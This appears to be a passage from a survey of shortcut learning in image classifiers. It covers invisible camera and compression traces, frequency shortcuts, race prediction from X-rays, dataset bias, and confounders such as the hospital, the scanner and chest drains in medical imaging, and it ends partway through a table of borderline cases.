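To study camera settings, the researchers used about 40 million captioned web pictures from Re-LAION-2B whose files still recorded the settings. A program sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, as expected, since photographers use long lenses to magnify distant players. Aperture, the size of the lens opening, differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear, and exposure time differed between pictures of birds and kitchens.

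They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. The first was a random sample. The second included only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and ISO speed, which strengthened the link. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which weakened the link. They trained a ResNet-50 on each subset with CLIP's method of matching pictures to captions.

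| Subset | Cramér's V | Interference from camera type | Recognition of ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | 0.396 | Highest | Worst |
| Random sample | 0.255 | Between the two | Between the two |
| Weaker link | 0.166 | Usually lowest | Best |

These values of V are not comparable with those for ImageNet because the settings and categories differ. Selecting pictures by topic also changed how common some topics were, but the same topics remained among the most common in all three subsets.

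### Encoding a trace and being misled by it

In the web experiment, how well a probe could identify camera settings did not clearly follow the strength of the link, whereas interference did. *Invisible Shortcuts* therefore measures the two separately. To measure interference, the researchers label each test picture by its most similar training pictures, in two arrangements. Suppose that the test picture shows a cow. In the helpful arrangement, the other cows have its compression setting and all other animals have a different one. In the harmful arrangement, the other animals have its setting and the cows do not. The *distraction* is the difference in accuracy:

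$$\Delta = \left|A_{\text{helpful}} - A_{\text{harmful}}\right|$$

Δ would be 0 if the compression setting did not affect which pictures seem similar. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and for three attempts to reduce its sensitivity to that setting. The added changes were random blurring, recolouring and conversion to grey. The researchers added the corrective layer afterwards and trained it to make the compression setting hard to predict.

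| Version of ResNet-50 | Compression level identified (chance 16.7%) | Distraction from compression | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 78.2% |
| Added changes to training pictures | 30.7% | 1.4 points | 77.3% |
| Corrective layer | 31.2% | 0.8 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 points | 76.5% |

With both remedies, a probe still detects the trace better than chance, but the trace hardly affects the answers. The effect on the standard network is also small, with a difference of 2.7 points between the most helpful and the most harmful arrangement. Ramos and colleagues found the largest effects in vision-language models and the smallest in models trained on pictures alone. The remedies also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type.

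A trace can also be the feature a model is meant to use. Telling camera photos from generated images requires a model that detects such traces. A simple detector built on the standard ResNet-50 was right only 57.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors built on networks trained with a strong compression link did better.

### Frequency in pictures

Many invisible traces are easier to describe by *frequency*, which is how quickly brightness or colour changes across a picture. Take a row of four pixels with the values 110, 90, 60 and 40. It is the sum of three simpler rows:

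| Part | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Slow change (low frequency) | +25 | +25 | −25 | −25 |
| Fast change (high frequency) | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum | 110 | 90 | 60 | 40 |

The slow part could be light from a window on the left, and the fast part could be the threads of a cloth. Removing the slow part leaves 85, 65, 85 and 65, the same cloth in even light. Real programs split whole pictures into many smooth waves of different speeds and directions. JPEG's 64 patterns are such waves.

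### Frequency shortcuts

A *frequency shortcut* is reliance on a small set of frequencies that is enough to produce a particular label. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for such sets in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time and recorded how much the network's error grew. They then filtered all the test pictures to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class.

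If the network still recognises zebras from the zebra frequencies alone, those frequencies are enough for it to identify a zebra. If it also labels filtered pictures of other things "zebra", the frequencies bias it towards that label whatever the picture shows. The table gives both figures for a ResNet-18 and for a copy trained on pictures with repainted surfaces.

| Network | Class | Recognised in full pictures | Recognised in filtered pictures | Other filtered pictures given this label |
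|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| Standard | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| Standard | Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Repainted surfaces | Zebra | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Repainted surfaces | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 54.7% |

Repainting removed the shortcut for zebras but produced one for Siamese cats. The zebra frequencies correspond to texture and the cat frequencies to shape, so frequency shortcuts overlap with cues that people can see. But the filtered pictures look very unlike photographs, and a network may give the same label to any strange image. This could explain some of the high figures in the last column.

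Networks do not always learn low frequencies first. When Wang and colleagues gave one class of artificial pictures a distinctive band of frequencies, networks learned that class first, whether the band was low or high.

The original method would have taken an estimated 354 days on the full ImageNet. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced this to about nine days by testing groups of frequencies and narrowing the search in stages. In their most extreme case, the class "window screen", a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of unfiltered pictures but 94% of filtered ones, perhaps because the filter removed whatever was behind the mesh. But they counted only how many window screens the network recognised, and a filter that keeps the frequencies of a mesh may make other pictures look like window screens too.

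Networks generally did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when the test pictures were new photographs or had added noise, blur or weather effects. They did worse on the shortcut classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys, which, unlike the other test pictures, do not preserve most of the texture. A good score on pictures that differ from the training data may therefore only mean that the shortcut is still present in them.

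### Low frequencies where texture is the intended feature

When the task is to recognise a surface, the shortcut can lie in the lowest frequencies instead. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied pictures of tissue, textiles and ground terrain, among others. They removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test pictures, then trained new networks on the filtered training pictures. They say a network has a low-frequency shortcut if its answers depend mainly on the lowest frequencies and removing these improves accuracy on familiar data.

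Removing the low frequencies raised accuracy on familiar data by up to 10%. On tissue from the colon and rectum, for instance, a ResNet-50 went from 84% to 88%. On everyday objects the gain was only 0.6%. Any gain from discarding information is surprising, since shortcuts usually work well on familiar data. The low frequencies seem to support a rule that is easy to learn but less accurate than one based on fine detail. Şirin and colleagues acknowledge that calling this a "shortcut" stretches the word's usual meaning.

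Removing low frequencies raised accuracy on shifted data by up to 40%, but this figure comes from pictures with artificial fog. Fog mostly changes low frequencies, and the researchers removed these after adding the fog. This also removed much of the fog, so the gain can't be attributed only to the network learning a better rule. Photographs of everyday objects in real settings, such as grass and water, are a better guide. When the researchers tested networks on a setting missing from their training, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 8%.

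Blurring, which removes high frequencies and leaves low ones, barely affected networks trained on unaltered pictures of surfaces. This is further evidence that they relied on low frequencies. In galaxy and satellite images, removing the low frequencies lowered accuracy on familiar data by about 1%, so they did not meet the researchers' definition of a shortcut. CLIP's accuracy on ground terrain dropped sharply, which suggests that it needed the low frequencies.

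Şirin and colleagues describe low frequencies as background features such as shading and camera effects. Their experiments show that networks depend on these frequencies, but don't identify what produces them. A gradual change in colour across a tissue slide could come from uneven lighting, the stain or the tissue itself.

### Reading race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than biological category. The networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including chest X-rays from collections they had not trained on. Surprisingly, networks can also predict age, sex, smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, according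 to Glocker and colleagues.

Gichoya and colleagues looked for the source of the signal by testing other information on its own and by degrading the images. The figures below come from several chest X-ray datasets.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Unaltered chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
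| X-ray with the brightest areas clipped, to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

They also filtered the X-rays by frequency. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass pictures did well until the pictures were severely degraded. Networks trained on high-pass pictures did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. A ninth of the picture was usually enough, so the signal was not confined to one place.

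Networks could still predict race when trained on pictures from one hospital site or one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals probably don't fully explain the result. Such differences were worth checking because, as *AI pitfalls and what not to do* notes, COVID-19 models have learned to recognise the institution instead of the disease. Disease may be part of the explanation. Networks trained on data with equal disease distributions reached an AUC of only 0.75, although balancing the data may also have left fewer pictures for training.

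Two later studies of heart images give partial explanations. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos and did not transfer well between institutions. They seemed to predict race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between groups of patients. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks predicted race very accurately from heart MRI, and that accuracy remained high when the researchers removed the heart from the picture. Heatmaps highlighted fat under the skin and image artifacts. Neither result explains the chest X-rays, which show different things and come from different machines.

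The X-ray experiments show that the images contain information about race, but not that diagnostic models use it as a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so using any cue to race was not a shortcut. A network trained to find pneumonia might not encode or use the same information. The researchers state that they did not establish new differences in performance between racial groups, but they write that models "appear to make use of this capability", citing earlier studies that found such differences. Unequal performance is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it can have other causes.

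It is hard to measure directly how much a model relies on the cue to race when nobody knows which pixels carry it. The cue may also come from the patient's body and not from the equipment, so it may not be an invisible trace in the sense used here.

### Two meanings of "invisible"

People can miss a cue because their eyes cannot resolve it or because they see it without registering it. Comparing two versions of a picture side by side can show which. If people cannot tell a picture saved at JPEG quality 93 from the same picture at quality 95, their eyes cannot resolve the difference. They see a difference without registering it if they can tell the two versions apart but never mention it when describing one picture alone. The result can depend on the screen and the magnification, since the edges of JPEG squares may be visible only in an enlarged picture.

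*Invisible Shortcuts* calls its traces "largely" invisible. The experiment with 22 compression settings mostly concerns differences that people would struggle to see, but the networks trained on web pictures may have learned partly from blur and grain that anyone can see. A wide aperture blurs the background, a long exposure can blur moving things, and a high ISO speed can make a picture grainy, though few people would think of these effects as clues to the subject.

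Frequency shortcuts also vary in how visible they are. Some, such as a zebra's stripes or the mesh of a window screen, are easy to see. Slow shading across a tissue slide is visible too, but a pathologist looking at cells has little reason to attend to it. In the X-ray study, networks predicted race from high-pass images in which the radiologists could not make out anything. They also predicted it better than chance from X-rays reduced to 4 × 4 pixels, where anyone can see the sixteen grey squares but no one knows what in them indicates race.

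Once people know about uneven shading, they can look for it in the next slide, but even when they know about a difference in rounding, they need software that measures the pixel values to detect it.

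## How artifacts of one field differ from general dataset bias

A picture's subject, lighting and framing can reveal where it came from, as can traces left by a camera or scanner. *Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between a whole collection of pictures and the world, or between that collection and others. In 2011, the computer scientists Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros demonstrated it with a game called "Name That Dataset". They mixed pictures from several collections and trained a model to identify which collection each one came from. The model was right far more often than chance. They also found that a model trained on one collection did worse on pictures from other collections than on new pictures from its own.

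### Naming the collection

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections, partly to reduce this bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from a web crawl). They trained a network on a million pictures from each collection, then tested it on new pictures from the same three. It classified 84.7% of them correctly, against 33.3% for guessing.

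Twenty machine-learning researchers then tried the same task on 100 pictures each, with unlimited time and free access to the labelled training pictures. They averaged 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. Some had noticed that YFCC contains many people and landscapes and that DataComp contains many white backgrounds, but such clues reveal the source of few individual pictures. The 14 participants with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. Nine of them guessed how well a network would do, and seven said 80% or more, so they expected it to find differences they could not.

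The network had not simply memorised its training pictures, because it was tested on new ones. Liu and He also checked this by dividing pictures from YFCC at random into three pretend sets. A network could memorise which pictures belonged to which set if the sets were small enough, but it scored no better than chance on new pictures.

The network might also have relied on low-level traces, such as those left by each collection's JPEG settings. To test this, Liu and He damaged the pictures in ways that should disrupt such traces, then trained and tested a new network on the damaged pictures.

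| Change to all training and test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strongly altered colours | 80.2% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Strong random noise | 75.1% |
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

Shrinking a picture to 64 × 64 pixels should remove most traces of its JPEG settings, yet accuracy fell by only about six points. Low-level traces are therefore not necessary for the task, though the original network may still have used them when they were available.

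### What the bias consists of

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for differences between the same three collections. They reduced every picture to one kind of information and trained a new network on the result. They trained for less time, so accuracy on whole pictures was slightly lower.

| Information kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 82.0% |
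| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map showing the type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| All the pixels, in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |

These kinds of information overlap: the outline of an elephant, for example, also reveals that the picture shows an elephant. The figures therefore can't be read as separate shares of the bias, but they show that the collections differ in many ways. Even average colour helps tell the collections apart, because YFCC's pictures are darker.

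Zeng and colleagues trace some of the differences to how people built the datasets. YFCC has many outdoor scenes because its pictures come from Flickr, where users upload personal photographs and landscapes. DataComp's builders kept pictures that resembled ImageNet's, which may explain why DataComp's pictures contain the fewest kinds of object. They also kept pictures that CLIP matched closely to their captions, which favours pictures with writing in them.

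Liu and He found that the collections still do not substitute for one another. They trained networks without labels on each of six collections, and on every collection the network trained on it did best. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures, did best on average. Mixing sources therefore seems a simple way to reduce dataset bias.

### When the source becomes a clue to the label

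Dataset bias concerns how a collection samples the world, and it need not be correlated with any label. If all of YFCC's pictures are slightly dark, darkness does not help a network tell cows from camels. A *domain-specific artifact* is a visible mark or invisible trace that one field's own procedures produce and that is correlated with the label. Surgical ink on moles is an example, because doctors draw it on the ones they find suspicious.

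A difference between sources can turn into a clue to the label when someone combines them. Suppose that a trace $t$ reveals something about a picture's source $s$ but nothing further about its label $y$. Then

$$P(y \mid t) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid t)\,P(y \mid s)$$

However clearly the trace identifies the source $s$, it helps predict the label $y$ if and only if $P(y \mid s)$ varies between sources, meaning that the label is more common in some sources than in others.

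Two hypothetical hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays. Hospital A treats serious cases, and 400 of its patients are sick. Hospital B mostly does routine checks, and 20 of its patients are sick.

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 |

Now imagine a model that ignores disease and gives every patient at A a score of 1 and every patient at B a score of 0. There are 420 × 1,580 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the share of these pairs in which the sick patient gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. The model ranks a pair correctly if the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, and it ties if both are at the same hospital:

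$$\text{AUC} = \frac{400 \times 980 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(400 \times 600 + 20 \times 980)}{420 \times 1{,}580} \approx 0.79$$

All patients at the same hospital get the same score, so the model's AUC within either hospital is 0.5. It can't help a doctor decide which of them to treat, although its overall AUC makes it look like a moderately good diagnostic model. If 400 of hospital B's patients were sick as well, the overall AUC would also be 0.5, even though the X-rays would still reveal the hospital.

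### Pooling hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a real case much like this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives AUCs for networks trained on one or both of the larger sources, Mount Sinai and NIH.

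| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test pictures. But it was hardly better on Mount Sinai's pictures than the network trained only on Mount Sinai data, and no better on NIH's than the one trained only on NIH data. Ranking the combined pictures by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so much of the 0.931 could come from recognising the hospital.

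The pooled network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so pooling did not make it worse elsewhere, though that AUC is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The clearer problem is that the combined test made the network look much better than it was at any one hospital.

To test the cause, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two larger sources. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rates at the two sources varied from set to set. The third column gives the AUC, calculated from these rates, of a model whose only input is the hospital.

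| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, both sources together | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two sources had equal rates, the network did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did on the pooled test, but it did not improve on the Indiana data.

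A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and NIH. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not solve the problem, because other parts of the image also identify the hospital. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and on average 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

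Differences in which patients were X-rayed and how the X-rays were labelled also contributed to the difference in pneumonia rates. Mount Sinai's X-rays were mostly portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The researchers' program labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore predict both how sick its patients tend to be and how loosely their X-rays were labelled.

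Pooling was especially risky early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers needed pictures of a new disease quickly. If every COVID-19 picture comes from one source and every healthy picture from another, the source predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) report in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that recent networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that people had collected the training data in a way that was nearly ideal for producing shortcuts. The cues included left-right markers, written notes and image borders, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, which summarises their results.

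Careful data collection can help prevent spurious correlations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks each designed to detect one kind of difference. Sharpness and contrast distinguished pictures with COVID-19 from pictures without it in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. COVIDx therefore contains these spurious correlations, though a particular model trained on it might not use them.

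The problem affects microscope pictures of tissue as well as X-rays. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested large networks that turn these pictures into lists of numbers, and found that the medical centre a picture came from substantially influenced the output of every network.

Zech and colleagues' mixture of hospitals produced a misleading score because networks could use the hospital to predict the label. Liu and He's mixture of collections had no labels, so it helped without creating this problem. Mixing labelled sources risks a misleading score unless the label is about equally common in each.

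### Choosing the scanner

Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem, because a hospital may have several scanners and send different patients to each. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

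Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 12 scanners in the Mount Sinai system. About 3% showed a fracture. A model given only the image detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, but it could also tell the two most common types of scanner apart with an AUC of 1.00 and predict whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Another model, given no image but only details of the visit such as the scanner, department and priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

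To find out what the fracture model relied on, the researchers compared fractured hips with increasingly similar healthy cases.

| How the researchers chose X-rays without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Patients of similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Patients also similar in body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Visits also similar in scanner, department, priority and other details | 0.52 |

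On the last group, the model did no better than guessing. Matching does not change the bones in the images, so a model that recognised fractures should still have done well. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had predicted fractures indirectly, from information about the patient and the visit.

The way they built the classifier made this outcome more likely. They took a network pretrained on everyday photographs, reduced its output for each X-ray to ten numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. A thin crack in the bone may barely affect these numbers, so the classifier may have had little else to use. Only 572 of the training X-rays showed a fracture, which would also have made fractures harder to learn to detect.

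A network by Gale and colleagues kept its AUC of 0.99 in a similar test. It first located the hip joint, then examined it at a much higher resolution, and it was trained on more pictures, with a higher share of fractures. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer details for matching these patients, so the test was less demanding, but the result still suggests that a network can learn to recognise the fracture itself.

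The perfect score in this work was for identifying the scanner from the picture. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, a set of tools for finding shortcuts, mistakenly cite the work as a case in which the scanner predicted fractures perfectly.

A fully automatic system might reasonably use information about the patient, such as a recent fall. But a doctor who already knows about the fall may treat the model's score as separate evidence and count the fall twice. When Badgeley and colleagues combined the image's score with patient information as if the two were independent, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss was small, but a doctor could not correct the mistake without knowing what the score depended on.

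### Treatment in the picture

Treatment can also leave a mark in the picture. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or completely collapses. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Zech and colleagues note that drains are common in the NIH pictures labelled with pneumothorax, so a network may learn to recognise the drain, which is easier to see than a slightly collapsed lung. They raised this as a risk but did not measure it. Two other teams, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, have shown that drains affect how networks classify pneumothorax.

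Suppose that 80 of 100 images with a pneumothorax also show a chest drain. If a network detects 95% of the cases with a drain and 40% of those without, it detects 84 in all. In an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, it would detect only 40%. It would fail most often on undiagnosed patients, the ones it is supposed to help.

Testing the network at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on drains, because doctors there use them too. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on common medical practice may work well at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. A better test would compare the network's performance on treated and untreated patients at the same hospital.

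### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Researchers can test for drains or scanners only if they already suspect them as shortcuts. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used a test that requires only knowing where the disease should be visible. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest and made several versions of each. One version hid just the lungs, and another hid a box around them that covered much more of the picture. Two others showed only the lungs or only the box. They trained networks to recognise five conditions from each version.

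Even with the larger box hidden, the networks' AUCs were well above chance. The lowest was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so these facts alone are unlikely to explain the result. Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

Some areas outside the lungs are relevant to diagnosis. An enlarged heart, one of the conditions, remains visible when only the lungs are hidden, and fluid around the lungs may show at the edge of the hidden area. The comparison with lungs alone is also uncertain, because cutting along the outline removes useful evidence at the edge. Both versions also look unlike the complete X-rays these networks were trained on.

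To see whether the remaining evidence was medically useful, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to examine 75 pictures. The pictures with the lungs or the box hidden contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. The test involved only one doctor, who did not know the direction of the beam, and the researchers had chosen the pictures according to a network's scores. But the gap between the resident and the networks is large enough to suggest that the networks used cues that doctors do not.

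Some of the cues may be specific to PadChest. On another collection, ChestX-ray14, the AUCs of networks trained on images that excluded the lungs dropped to between 0.51 and 0.63. The AUCs of networks trained on complete X-rays also dropped considerably, to between 0.56 and 0.72.

Tests that hide part of an image can also miss a shortcut inside the hidden region. Sourget and colleagues repeated their experiment on glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, using photographs of the retina. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the pale cup at its centre. The networks appeared to rely on the disc too, with an AUC of 0.78 when only the disc was visible and 0.58, close to chance, when it was hidden.

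Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the researchers tested whether it affected the networks. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in pictures of eyes with glaucoma, the AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0. The network was clearly sensitive to the size of the visible area, but the enlarged area also included a ring of tissue around the disc, so this is not quite the same as showing a larger disc. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for groups that are rare in its training data.

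### A taxonomy of medical confounders

A *confounder* is a variable linked both to what the picture shows and to the diagnosis, such as the scanner in the hip X-rays. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts confounders in medical pictures into four groups, by whether they belong to the patient or the surroundings.

| Level | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Age, sex, race |
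| Patient | Anatomical | Properties of an organ, such as the size of the optic disc |
| Environment | External | Chest drains, tags and other objects or text |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion blur, differences between scanners |

Demographic confounders often stand in for anatomical ones. In pictures of skin, for example, a network that seems to rely on ethnicity may be relying on skin colour. Separating the two kinds of confounder makes it easier to choose a remedy.

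The taxonomy sorts confounders by what is in the picture, not by how they became linked to the diagnosis. Pooling is not a separate category because combining data from two hospitals can create a link through any of the four groups. For example, one hospital may have older patients, different tags and noisier scanners than the other.

Juodelyte and colleagues also tested examples from the taxonomy. In a growing share of the pictures showing disease, they added a tag, or added or removed noise too faint for people to see. They then tested the networks on a set in which only the pictures of healthy patients had the artifact. One group of networks was pretrained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images. The table shows results for chest CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images).

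| Artifact and pretraining | AUC without the link in training | AUC with the strongest link, reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Noise removed, ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Noise removed, RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 |

With a tag, the RadImageNet network's score also fell, to 0.22. The two kinds of pretraining gave similar results on ordinary tests, so developers would have had no reason to prefer one. The researchers suggest that networks learn to look for letters from ImageNet because letters help identify objects such as computer keyboards.

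RadImageNet contains no X-rays, and on X-rays with added noise its networks relied on the noise about as much as the others did. The advantage of medical pretraining was also smaller when sex was the confounder, which the researchers used as a more realistic example. The training sets were small, with 500 CT images and as few as 248 X-rays, which may have made the networks more likely to rely on simple cues.

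Tags cause similar problems when nobody has planted them. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify the direction of the X-ray beam. A network trained on X-rays with their original text became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text. Networks trained without the text did well.

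### Outside medicine

A shortcut in another field may not be a domain-specific artifact. Cajas and colleagues tried their tools on CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces in which blond hair and heavy make-up are strongly linked to the person's sex. That link comes from who is in the collection and how they present themselves, not from how the pictures were taken or handled.

Wildlife research is a closer match to medicine, because each camera trap has its own mix of animals, much as each hospital has its own mix of patients. If Beery and colleagues' infrared cameras happened to stand where bobcats were common, the biologists' choice of equipment and location could lead a model to learn the look of infrared images as a clue to bobcats.

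Beery and colleagues found a higher error rate at new locations, which is consistent with this, but the scenery changed along with the camera. To separate the effect of the camera from that of the scenery, biologists could put an infrared camera and a white-flash camera at the same spot and compare a network's predictions for the same animal.

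## Where the kinds overlap, and other ways to sort them

The three kinds of shortcut can overlap because "background" describes where a cue is, "texture" describes what sort of visual information it is, and "artifact" describes how it got into the picture. The infrared look of a camera-trap picture is an artifact because it comes from the equipment, but it also covers the scenery behind the animal. The grass behind a cow is in the background and is also a fine, repeated pattern, although researchers who study texture usually mean the surface of the object itself.

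### Four borderline cases

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found a borderline case among sharks. Their method changes a picture $x_0$ to make a classifier as confident as possible in a class $k$ that the researchers choose:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{d(x,\,x_0)\,\le\,\epsilon} \; \log p(k \mid x)$$

Here $d$ measures how much the picture has changed and $\epsilon$ is the most it may change. Changing a picture of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" made a shark appear, but changing it towards "white shark" made a grid appear. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the photographer. The bars are background because they are outside the shark's outline, and they are also an artifact because they are in the picture as a result of how someone took it.

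Other models may associate white sharks with different things. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five vision-language models on cues suggested by GPT-4. The strongest cue for white sharks was fish in three of the models, the ocean in another and a boat in the fifth.

A blurred background is also both background and artifact, because the blur surrounds the subject but comes from the lens. It appears as a lack of fine detail. Photographers use it to make a subject stand out, as *Rendering Natural Camera Bokeh Effect with Deep Learning* (2020) explains. *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network* (2021) added artificial blur to sharp photographs and found only a minor effect on classifiers. This suggests that blur rarely prevents recognition, but a network might still rely on blur if it was associated with one class in training.

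For a simpler, invented example, suppose a shop photographs all its shoes against a white backdrop, while its hat pictures come from customers' outdoor photographs. The backdrop is background because of where it is, and an artifact because someone hung it up for the photograph. Roder and Schweighofer define background by place alone, as everything outside the object's outline. By that definition, the backdrop, the cage and a name in the corner of a picture are all background, and swapping the background removes all three.

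A chest drain is an artifact of treatment, but it is not simply background, because it passes through the chest wall and can lie across the lung, where doctors look for signs of collapse. Hiding everything outside the lungs may therefore not remove it.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found an AUC of 0.85 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. The difference alone does not prove that the network used the drain, since a collapsed lung that needs a drain may be larger and easier to see. But *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* grouped cases by size and found that, in every group, CheXNet, a network for chest X-rays, did poorly on cases without drains.

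The table sorts these cases and five others.

| Cue | Where it is | Visual form | How it got there | Can people see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind a cow | Outside the object | Texture and colour | Cows graze there | Yes |
| Grain of an animal's coat | On the object | Texture | It is part of the animal | Yes |
| Graffiti on a freight car | On the object | Lines and colour | Someone painted the car | Yes |
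| Cage bars near a white shark | Outside the object | Repeated bars | The cage protects the photographer | Yes |
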